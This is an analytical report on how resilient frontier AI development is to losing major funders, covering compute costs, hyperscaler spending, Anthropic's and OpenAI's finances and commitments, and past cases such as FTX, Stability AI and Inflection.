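# How resilient frontier AI development is to the loss of a few large funders

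## What does frontier AI cost, and who pays for it?

Frontier AI development means building frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. The few companies that do this, called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX (which now owns the developer xAI). Their largest expense is computing power, or compute, which analysts measure in arithmetic operations or in equivalents of a standard AI chip. A small group of technology companies and their financiers pay for most of this compute, spending several hundred billion dollars a year. Whether AI progress could survive a funding contraction, a sharp fall in the money available to the field, depends first on who pays whom and for what.

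### The chain of payment

Some of the money comes from customers, who pay subscriptions for chatbots or a fee each time their own software uses a model. That income has not covered the cost of growing for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two big independent developers. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion, according to the accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Investors made up the difference. They include venture capital firms, other technology companies and sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds.

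The developers then spend much of the money on renting chips, because they own very few. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. Most of these suppliers are hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres: Amazon, Google (whose parent company is Alphabet), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a smaller company that borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out. Hyperscalers and neoclouds pay chipmakers, mainly Nvidia, as well as builders and power companies. The hyperscalers long covered this spending with profits from older businesses such as advertising, software and retail, but now they also borrow.

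Fewer companies are involved in funding and supplying Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, because a parent company pays for the laboratory and owns most of the chips. SpaceX trains its own models and also rents some of its data centres to Anthropic and Google.

The cost of building data centres helps explain why AI developers rent them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion to build and equip. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to company disclosures recorded in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Building that much capacity from scratch would cost roughly $70 billion, more than five times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

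### Training, experiments and serving customers

Developers use compute for final training runs, research experiments, and inference. In a final training run, thousands of chips adjust a model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, until the model is ready for release. Research experiments come before this run and go on all the time. They include small trial runs, generating artificial training data, and training whole models that the company never releases. Inference is running the finished model to answer customers' requests.

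AI developers spend most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that had published accounts before listing their shares. Final runs took about 12% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax.

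Companies seldom publish the cost of a run, so outsiders work it out from the number of operations:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations on chips that peak at about 10¹⁵ operations per second needs about 110 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs around $225 million. Both the utilisation and the price are within the ranges that Denain and Wu assume. Halving the utilisation doubles the cost, which is why their error bars are wide. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and without that model its share drops to about 12%. Still, all three companies spent most of their research money on finding out what to train.

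Newer totals are much larger. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research and training compute and about $2.7 billion on inference. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, about as much as its total expenses for 2025. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. In 2025, it split its compute about evenly between research and inference.

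No one outside the company knows the 2026 split. If OpenAI still divided the $50 billion evenly between research and serving customers, and final training runs still took a tenth of the research half, it would spend about $25 billion on serving customers, $22 billion on experiments and $2.5 billion on final training runs. The shares may well have changed, but which ones are largest matters for resilience. A developer short of money could cut experiments deeply and still run its existing models, and even finish a large training run, though it would know less about what to put into the next one.

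### What the hyperscalers spend

The four largest hyperscalers are nearly doubling their capital spending in a single year. This is the money they put into lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power supply. The 2026 plans below come from company statements collected in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The 2025 figures are Epoch AI's, except Amazon's, which is the company's own guidance as Invezz reported it late that year.

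| Company | 2025, $ billion | 2026, $ billion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 125 | 220 | 1.8× |
| Alphabet | about 90 | up to 205 | 2.3× |
| Microsoft | about 110 | about 170 | 1.5× |
| Meta | 72 | up to 145 | 2.0× |
| Total | about 400 | up to 740 | 1.9× |

SpaceX plans to spend up to $88 billion more in 2026. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, three times what it spent in 2024.

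These numbers are not fully comparable. Microsoft counts some leased equipment as capital spending, while Alphabet and Oracle count only cash payments. None of the companies discloses how much of its total goes to AI, and a substantial part of Amazon's goes to warehouses. Epoch AI used regulatory filings to measure five companies' capital spending on the same basis, and found that it grew 72% a year between mid-2023 and the end of 2025.

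Cash from operations has grown by only about 23% a year, according to another Epoch AI analysis reported by The Decoder, and capital spending overtook it in the second quarter of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). In the third quarter Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all had negative free cash flow, meaning that they spent more on capital assets than their operations brought in. Microsoft did not. Alphabet had by then raised $85 billion by selling new shares, and Amazon had sold bonds. The hyperscalers are still rich, and Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in profit in its latest fiscal year. But most of them now need outside money to pay for the whole build-out, which until recently they could fund themselves.

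Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle) have also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending on leases, equipment, buildings and energy, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion. About $1.3 trillion of the total is for leases that have yet to begin, some of them 30 years long, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. The count isn't a clean measure of AI spending, because it includes items unrelated to data centres, such as Meta's consumer gadgets and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. It also omits existing debts and leases, as *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (IT之家, 2026) points out, so it isn't a full list of what the companies owe.

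Such promises probably make the funding safer in the short run, because a company that has signed a lease cannot simply change its mind. But Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) notes that the parties could renegotiate many of these contracts. Forecasters also expect spending to level off even without a crisis. The consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* is that yearly spending will rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay close to that level until 2030.

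### Who owns the chips

Years of such spending have left a few companies with most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, while all Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

Nobody publishes a register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them. It first estimates how many exist, mostly by dividing chipmakers' revenue by average prices, and then assigns them to owners. For Nvidia's chips, it relies on the company's statements that its four or five biggest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each buyer's capital spending. It counts all the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as theirs. The hyperscalers buy little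 more than half of Nvidia's output but own 71% of all AI compute because they also own these in-house chips. Google's make up almost four-fifths of its compute, or about a fifth of the world's.

To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts each one into Nvidia H100 equivalents based on its peak speed at low-precision arithmetic. A Google chip that is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure counts as 2.3 H100s. The conversion doesn't account for differences in memory and software, so it suits training better than inference, where memory is often the limiting factor.

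Epoch AI acknowledges gaps in its data. It counts a large minority of chips as "Other", without a full breakdown. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Outside investors partly own some data centres that the data assign to one technology company. The series also stops at the end of 2025, when Nvidia was reporting that its sales were growing faster to other customers than to hyperscalers, so the rise from 63% to 71% may have slowed or stopped since. But even with an error of several points either way, no other group of buyers is now large enough to take over quickly if two or three of these owners stopped buying.

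Hyperscalers use their chips for frontier AI, but they also rent them to thousands of ordinary businesses and use them to rank posts and choose advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Concentrated ownership still matters because independent developers have few places other than the hyperscalers to rent compute at the scale they need.

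### Four kinds of loss

"Losing a funder" covers several different events, which strike the chain at different points.

If shareholders stopped investing, it would affect independent developers first, since they depend on new capital to cover the gap between income and costs. Anthropic alone had raised $126.8 billion by mid-2026, according to PitchBook (2026). A developer that can't raise more may still be able to keep its models running on customers' payments while it cuts research.

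If lenders stop lending, the owners of data centres suffer before the developers do. Neoclouds suffer most because they buy their chips with borrowed money. Construction slows and orders for new chips fall. Installed compute, the stock of chips already running, stays in place unless an owner goes bankrupt, and even then the chips pass to a new owner.

A hyperscaler could reduce a developer's supply of compute by declining to extend a contract, delivering capacity late, or keeping chips for its own laboratory. Google, for instance, supplies Anthropic and competes with it. The developer may then be unable to buy the compute it needs, even with billions in the bank.

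Customers may stop buying, or buy less than planned. Their payments are the only money in the funding chain that developers don't have to repay or exchange for a share of the company, and every other funder is counting on them. Developers tend to publish run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. This measure makes a fast-growing company look larger than its past year's revenue would, but it would fall just as abruptly if customers left.

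One shock could cause all four, partly because the same companies fill several roles. Amazon rents compute to Anthropic and in April 2026 promised to invest up to $25 billion more in it, according to InterCapital. Microsoft is a shareholder in OpenAI and its largest supplier. Nvidia sells the chips and buys stakes in the companies that use them, with 296 venture deals since 2023, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX*. If Amazon or Microsoft ran into trouble, a developer could lose an investor and a compute supplier at the same time.

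Axios, citing a Morgan Stanley analysis, explains that builders and suppliers use a hyperscaler's promise of future payment as security for their own loans, so they can put up a data centre before the hyperscaler has paid anything. AI developers have in turn signed compute commitments, which are contracts to buy computing capacity in future years. Developers often have to pay for this capacity even if they don't use it.

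If sales of AI services disappoint for a year, investors will value the developers lower, and the developers will struggle to raise the money for their commitments. Hyperscalers and neoclouds were counting on that money, so their forecasts will fall too, and lenders will ask them for higher interest or refuse to lend. The hyperscalers and neoclouds will then order fewer chips, which will reduce Nvidia's revenue and leave it with less to invest in developers. The sequence could also begin with the lenders or with a fall in the stock market. On October 30, 2026, the Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of concern about hyperscalers' spending and a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

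Such a spiral would have limits. Google and Meta earn money from AI in their advertising businesses regardless of what happens to OpenAI, and Microsoft's profits rest on its long-established software business. These companies could keep spending at a lower level for years if their shareholders allowed it. A shock is therefore more likely to cause deep cuts across the whole chain than a complete stop, with the neoclouds and independent developers in the weakest position.

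### Three measures of resilience

How much harm a deep funding cut would do depends on what one wants to preserve. The least demanding goal is for people to still be able to use models as good as today's best at a price they can afford. That requires installed compute, electricity and a copy of the model. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so copies would survive even if its maker went bankrupt.

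A stronger requirement is that the frontier keeps advancing, meaning that someone later trains a model clearly better than the best one before the funding cut. That model could come from a different company or country, and it might take much longer than it would have without the cut.

The most demanding measure is whether the frontier keeps advancing at its present pace. One common gauge of pace is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Progress on such gauges has come from both more compute and better methods. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability developers get from a given amount of compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a developer triples its chips in a year and its methods become twice as efficient,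 its effective compute grows sixfold. If it kept the same chips, its effective compute would only double, unless its methods improved faster than before.

A funding contraction could therefore leave the first measure intact and destroy the third. The gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build but only about $0.9 billion a year to run. Once it is built, the owner has a strong incentive to keep running it and selling its output, even at prices too low to justify building another.

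## How dependent are the leading developers on a few backers?

How much a frontier developer depends on others is largely determined by whether its parent company owns the developer's chips, as the parents of Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and xAI do. OpenAI rents its chips, but Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, possibly slightly more than Google DeepMind. Anthropic had far fewer than OpenAI, and xAI probably had the fewest of the five.

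### Laboratories inside larger companies

Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory each depend on one backer, their parent company. If customers stopped paying for AI services, both would suffer less than OpenAI or Anthropic, because their parents earn most of their revenue from advertising. No outside supplier could easily cut off their compute either. The main danger is that the parents' shareholders and lenders could withdraw their support. Alphabet and Meta now spend more than their operations bring in, so they would then have to choose what to cut.

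Google might not put Google DeepMind first in that choice, since the laboratory shares the chips with the rest of the company. Outsiders can't see how Google divides them, so Epoch AI's estimate of the laboratory's compute ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. In a contraction, Google could give its researchers more of its existing chips or rent those chips out for cash.

xAI's position is odder, because its parent, SpaceX, earns money by renting chips to a competitor. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, describes agreements under which Anthropic will pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity, over terms that run into 2029. Anthropic expects the bill to reach $3.1 billion a month in December 2026. That is $37 billion a year, or about two-fifths of the most that SpaceX plans to spend on capital assets in 2026. After early 2027 either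 company can cancel on 90 days' notice.

Losing a single customer, Anthropic, would hurt xAI, as would losing the shareholders and lenders who fund SpaceX's expansion. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would still have the chips and could give them to xAI, but it would have to find another way to pay for them.

### Anthropic's income and compute bill

Much more is known about Anthropic than about the other developers, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. It filed its prospectus (Form S-1) on October 26, 2026, and amended it twice in November. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about fourteen times its revenue in the same period of 2025.

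Reports on the filing disagree about how much of this went to research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts research computing and infrastructure costs at $9.7 billion in the first half. That can't be right, because Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure costs were $8.945 billion, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). The $9.7 billion may be the whole research budget, including salaries.

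A better estimate comes from subtracting the cost of serving customers, which Kahn puts at $2.4 billion, from the $8.945 billion. That would leave about $6.5 billion for research. This fits the finding in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) that serving customers took less than a third of the compute bill.

Anthropic also told investors that it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on compute. The breakdown in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) shows that the claim holds for the second quarter alone, but over the half-year the ratio was 1.8 ($16.286 billion divided by $8.945 billion). In the table, the first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter's, and the third-quarter figures come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

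| Period | Revenue, $ billion | Compute, $ billion | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2025 | – | – | 0.7 |
| First quarter 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| First half 2026 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.7 |

The ratio swings because Anthropic orders most of its compute long before it knows how much it will sell. When sales surge, as they did in the spring, the same chips bring in more money. When the company runs short of chips, it has to rent more at short notice and at a high price. In the third quarter, $5.0 billion of its compute, about half the bill, came under short-term commitments that cost "significantly more" than its long-term contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

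Partly for that reason, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The loss includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation scheme. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had an operating margin of 15% excluding those charges and share-based pay.

In 2025, Anthropic needed investors' money to cover its costs. But in the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash, and it spent only $482 million on capital assets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised over the company's life and $131 billion still on hand. If shareholders had stopped investing that autumn, Anthropic could have carried on at its existing size.

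### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic plans to grow. In October it disclosed at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, including at least $389.9 billion from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that includes xAI. The second figure is less firm than "at least" suggests, because it includes the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX. That amount is a maximum, and Anthropic can avoid it by cancelling.

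The other three contracts are much harder to leave. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a minimum amount each, whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can end each contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it. It can also drop any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver. By November the three minimums totaled $276.2 billion, after Google's rose to $121.3 billion.

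The November amendments also gave a total for Anthropic's compute commitments, including leases on chips and data centres. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the latest total at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the slightly smaller total published a week earlier was for deals that Anthropic could cancel or that depended on conditions. That leaves roughly $680 billion that Anthropic can't easily avoid.

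Anthropic has committed to spend far more on cloud services than its customers have committed to spend with it. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, it had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, roughly 2% of its cloud commitments.

Some evidence suggests that customers will stay. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers as a group were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. But that figure comes from a boom, so it is little evidence of what the same businesses would do in a recession or if a rival offered a similar model for less. Price cuts and discounts already took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

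Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company will lose customers to competitors if it orders too little compute and may not be able to pay if it orders too much. He said in December 2025 that it plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. Its compute orders are therefore more cautious than their size suggests, provided that this scenario is pessimistic enough.

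### Amazon and Google as shareholders, suppliers and resellers

Two companies that Anthropic has to pay are also among its largest shareholders. Amazon began investing in 2023 and had put in around $8 billion before 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). It bought about $5 billion more in shares under an agreement signed in April 2026, and Google bought about $10 billion of the same type of shares under a March agreement. The agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, though either investor can waive its own cap. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic, which did not convert into shares because conversion would have taken Amazon over its cap.

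Both companies supply much of Anthropic's compute. In a May 2026 statement, Anthropic (2026) called Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, its primary cloud provider and training partner. Both companies also sell Claude, Anthropic's model, to their cloud customers. For example, a bank that uses Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, is a customer of both Amazon and Anthropic.

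Amazon's roles as Anthropic's investor, chip supplier and reseller make a sudden break between them unlikely. If Amazon cut off the chips, it would damage its own investment, lose a customer that has promised it $110 billion, and have less to sell on Bedrock. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Anthropic reached in November, a 12% stake would be worth $180 billion. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings.

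If Anthropic and Amazon ended their relationship, Anthropic would lose an investor, a supplier and a sales channel. Amazon can also choose to collect its old loans by keeping money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements, so it could be repaid even if Anthropic were short of cash.

Slower deliveries of compute are a more realistic danger than a cut-off. Anthropic warned investors that Google, Amazon and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It added that they could learn about its business from the compute it orders.

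Anthropic might not receive the further investment that Google and Amazon have promised if its sales or the construction of computing capacity stalled, which is when it would need the money most. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on request, but it can defer some of this if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, each conditional on Anthropic reaching a milestone for compute capacity.

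The hyperscalers' power over Anthropic comes from their data centres, and neither company can use its shares to take control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, while a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

Anthropic is trying to reduce that power in two ways. It has spent years on software that moves work between Google's, Amazon's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so it could still run its models elsewhere if it lost one supplier. It is also setting up dedicated data centres under the name Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the land and power and run the sites, while Anthropic leases the equipment, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years. Broadcom, a chip designer that works on Google's AI chips, may provide up to $42 billion of financing. With these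 data centres, Anthropic would depend less on its competitors and more on whoever finances the equipment.

For now, SpaceX may be the supplier that needs the closest attention. Sean calculates that the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total about $34 billion a year, averaged over their contracts. SpaceX's capacity will cost $37 billion a year once it is all running. SpaceX also has its own frontier laboratory and will soon be able to take the capacity back with three months' notice.

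### What the share sale changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 18, 2026, at $83 each. The price was above the expected range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion. It was the largest initial public offering ever, ahead of SpaceX's, and Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). Some existing shareholders also sold shares, so not all of the money went to the company.

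Public investors can clearly replace Amazon and Google as a source of capital. The sale raised more than twice the $35 billion that the two companies still had to provide under their agreements, even though it took place during a bad period for AI stocks, when lenders were already growing wary of data centres. By December 4 the shares were 45% above the offer price. A company whose shares are doing that well can sell more of them, although this would quickly become harder if the price fell.

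Even with this money, Anthropic would still depend on the hyperscalers' data centres. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $81.3 billion would build and equip about two gigawatts, while the agreements Anthropic signed in the spring were for up to five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. To build its own data centres, Anthropic would also need land, a grid connection and a place in the queue for chips, and it would have to keep renting during construction.

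### How long Anthropic's money would last

A rough stress test can separate what Anthropic can afford today from what it has promised to buy. Suppose that after September 30, 2026, no investor or lender gave it any more money. It had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, or $131.9 billion together. (It also had $14.8 billion of undrawn credit, which is left out here because banks may be less willing to lend in a crisis.)

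At its third-quarter size, Anthropic wouldn't need the reserve. A 15% margin on $17.0 billion of revenue leaves $2.5 billion after a compute bill of $9.9 billion. The company could therefore spend about $12.4 billion a quarter from its sales on compute, or $50 billion a year, compared with the annual rate of $39 billion it was spending.

If sales fell until they covered everything except research compute, the reserve would have to pay for that compute. It cost about $29 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, assuming research took the same share of the bill as in the first half. The reserve would last about four and a half years at that rate, or ten years at the first-half rate of about $13 billion a year.

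The commitments are much heavier. After the $70.7 billion due in the first year, Anthropic expects another $381 billion by the end of 2030. Spread evenly over those three and a quarter years, that is $117 billion a year. The amount it would have to take from its reserve each year is:

yearly shortfall = commitments due − (revenue − costs other than compute)

If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level and other costs did not change, the shortfall would be about $21 billion in the first year and $67 billion in each year after that. The table shows when the reserve would run out, with and without the proceeds of the share sale. The last column is based on the generous assumption that Anthropic receives the full $81.3 billion.

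| Revenue after September 2026 | Reserve gone, without the share sale | Reserve gone, with the share sale |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter level | Spring 2029 | Summer 2030 |
| Falls by half | Summer 2028 | Spring 2029 |

These dates depend on the assumptions. They would be later if Anthropic completed a separate $26 billion placement it planned alongside the share sale, or if payments were larger towards 2030 than in 2028. They would be earlier if the commitments included extra Google-designed chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion.

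The test also makes the harsh assumption that Anthropic stops growing. To cover $117 billion a year of compute without drawing on its reserve, Anthropic would need revenue of about $135 billion, twice the third-quarter rate. Revenue grew 47% in that quarter, and two more quarters of such growth would be enough. So the plans are affordable if growth slows sharply, but not if it stops for several years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reached a compatible conclusion from Anthropic's case, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

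Anthropic would also have advance warning and could cancel the SpaceX agreements, which would save $37 billion a year, more than half of the later shortfall. It would be cutting expansion first, giving up one of its biggest sources of new compute, but it would keep its models running and still have a large research programme.

If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing at its recent rate, it would exceed even the company's commitments. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the compute bill at only $433 million in 2023. Another fourfold increase from the third-quarter rate would bring annual spending to nearly $160 billion, more than twice what Anthropic is due to pay in the year to September 2027.

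### OpenAI's position

OpenAI's reserves are about as large as Anthropic's were before Anthropic's share sale, but OpenAI is using them up. OpenAI is still private and doesn't have to publish accounts, so its figures come from leaks and may not follow standard accounting rules. The most recent figures are in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

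| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, yearly rate | $68 billion (third quarter) | about $50 billion (November) |
| Compute, yearly rate | $39 billion (third quarter) | about $50 billion (committed for 2026) |
| Cash flow | +$3.4 billion (first half of 2026) | −$45 billion (forecast for 2026) |
| Reserve | $132 billion, before the share sale | $130 billion |

OpenAI's run-rate revenue at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier, and roughly 20% below the company's expectations. OpenAI brings in about $1 for each dollar it has committed to compute this year, compared with $1.70 for Anthropic.

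The size of OpenAI's longer-term commitments is uncertain. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He did not say how much of that OpenAI would owe if it changed its plans, so the calculation that Anthropic's filing allows is not possible for OpenAI.

The loss of shareholders would hurt OpenAI most. At the 2026 rate of use, its reserve would last just under three years, and investors have already been slow to fill its latest funding round. OpenAI is also more exposed to lenders than Anthropic is, because two of its main suppliers, Oracle and CoreWeave, borrow heavily to build. Problems at OpenAI can also hurt its suppliers. CoreWeave's shares dropped 12% on December 4, when reports of OpenAI's slowdown were weighing on AI stocks that were already falling over trouble at Nvidia.

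If OpenAI's compute spending tripled again next year, to $150 billion, while revenue stayed flat, the company would lose money at a rate of about $145 billion a year and run out in 11 months. If it held compute spending at $50 billion, its reserve would last three years. If it also stopped all research, which may account for half of its compute, the yearly loss would drop to about $20 billion and the reserve would last more than six years, assuming that its suppliers let it out of its contracts. ChatGPT would stay online during that time, but its models would fall further behind.

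## What happened when AI companies lost backers, from 2022 to 2026?

AI companies have lost backers before, though the sums were far smaller than what OpenAI needs today. Anthropic's largest investor went bankrupt in 2022. Stability AI ran short of money in 2024, and that same year Inflection lost most of its staff to one of its shareholders. In autumn 2026, lenders pulled back from much of the industry at once.

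### Anthropic after FTX

In April 2022, Anthropic raised $580 million, about $500 million of it from companies controlled by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Anthropic had raised $124 million before that, so his companies had supplied about 70% of its capital. FTX went bankrupt that November.

Anthropic kept the money because FTX had bought shares with it. FTX's administrators could have demanded repayment of a loan when it fell due, but they could only hold or sell shares. They sold them in 2024, in two batches, for a little over $1.3 billion. Anthropic neither paid nor received any of that money. The largest buyer was an arm of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund.

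Anthropic did lose an investor who might have paid for later rounds, but it soon found others. Google invested about $300 million around the end of 2022, Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, and Amazon promised up to $4 billion that September. There is no sign that the bankruptcy slowed Anthropic's research. But its two new backers, unlike the one it lost, had their own data centres and AI laboratories.

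Researchers who relied on Bankman-Fried's grants did worse. The staff of his charity, the FTX Future Fund, resigned the day before the bankruptcy filing and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety, decided to return the $1.25 million it had received.

### Stability AI and Inflection

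Stability AI, a London company, became famous in 2022 for Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates images. Forbes reported that the company was on course to spend $99 million on compute in 2023, against revenue of $11 million. By March 2024 it was behind on its bills. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned that month, and several of the researchers who created Stable Diffusion left too.

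New investors rescued Stability AI in June 2024 with about $80 million. Suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt and released the company from $300 million of future commitments. People kept using Stable Diffusion throughout because anyone could download it, and the company kept releasing new versions. The researchers who had left founded Black Forest Labs, which raised $31 million and released a strong image model, FLUX.1, in August 2024.

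So the field lost little, even though the company nearly failed. However, image models are cheap by frontier standards, and a team leaving OpenAI or Anthropic today could not do the same with $31 million. Anthropic spent more than that on compute every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026.

Inflection was well funded. It had raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, partly from Microsoft, to build chatbots and the models behind them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft also paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models, which Inflection used to repay its investors.

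Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi, online but turned to business software and gave up competing at the frontier, which left one fewer independent developer there. Two weeks before the deal, it had released a model that, by the company's own tests, came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute, but it never built a successor. Its former staff continued their research at Microsoft, which released its own large language model, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025.

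### The credit squeeze of autumn 2026

All three companies got into difficulty while money for AI was plentiful, so someone else could step in. By September 2026 it was much harder to borrow. Global issuance of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Banks are pulling back* (Mills, 2026). JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that the bank was tightening credit.

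That is a drop of 80%, but June was an unusually busy month. Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, puts issuance through May at nearly $236 billion, or about $47 billion a month. The two counts may not cover the same debts, but if they are roughly comparable, September's issuance was about half that monthly average.

Lenders worried that AI companies would not earn enough to repay them. The research firm Gartner forecast in October that AI providers would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn at most $3.6 trillion in related revenue. It also predicted that more than 80% of neoclouds would stop operating independently by then.

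CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, came under the most pressure. Its debt grew from $35.6 billion at the end of June to about $42.7 billion by early December. The table shows how the yields on that debt changed. A bond's yield is the yearly return for someone who buys it at the current price, so yields rise when investors sell and prices fall. The figures come from Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) and Ehsan (2026), in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*.

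| Date (2026) | Debt | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| June | Another company's bonds for a CoreWeave data centre | 7% |
| June | CoreWeave's own new bonds | 9.7% |
| Mid-October | The same CoreWeave bonds | about 15% |
| November 25 | CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 | 18% |
| November 25 | Planned loan backed by a contract with Meta | 7–7.5% |

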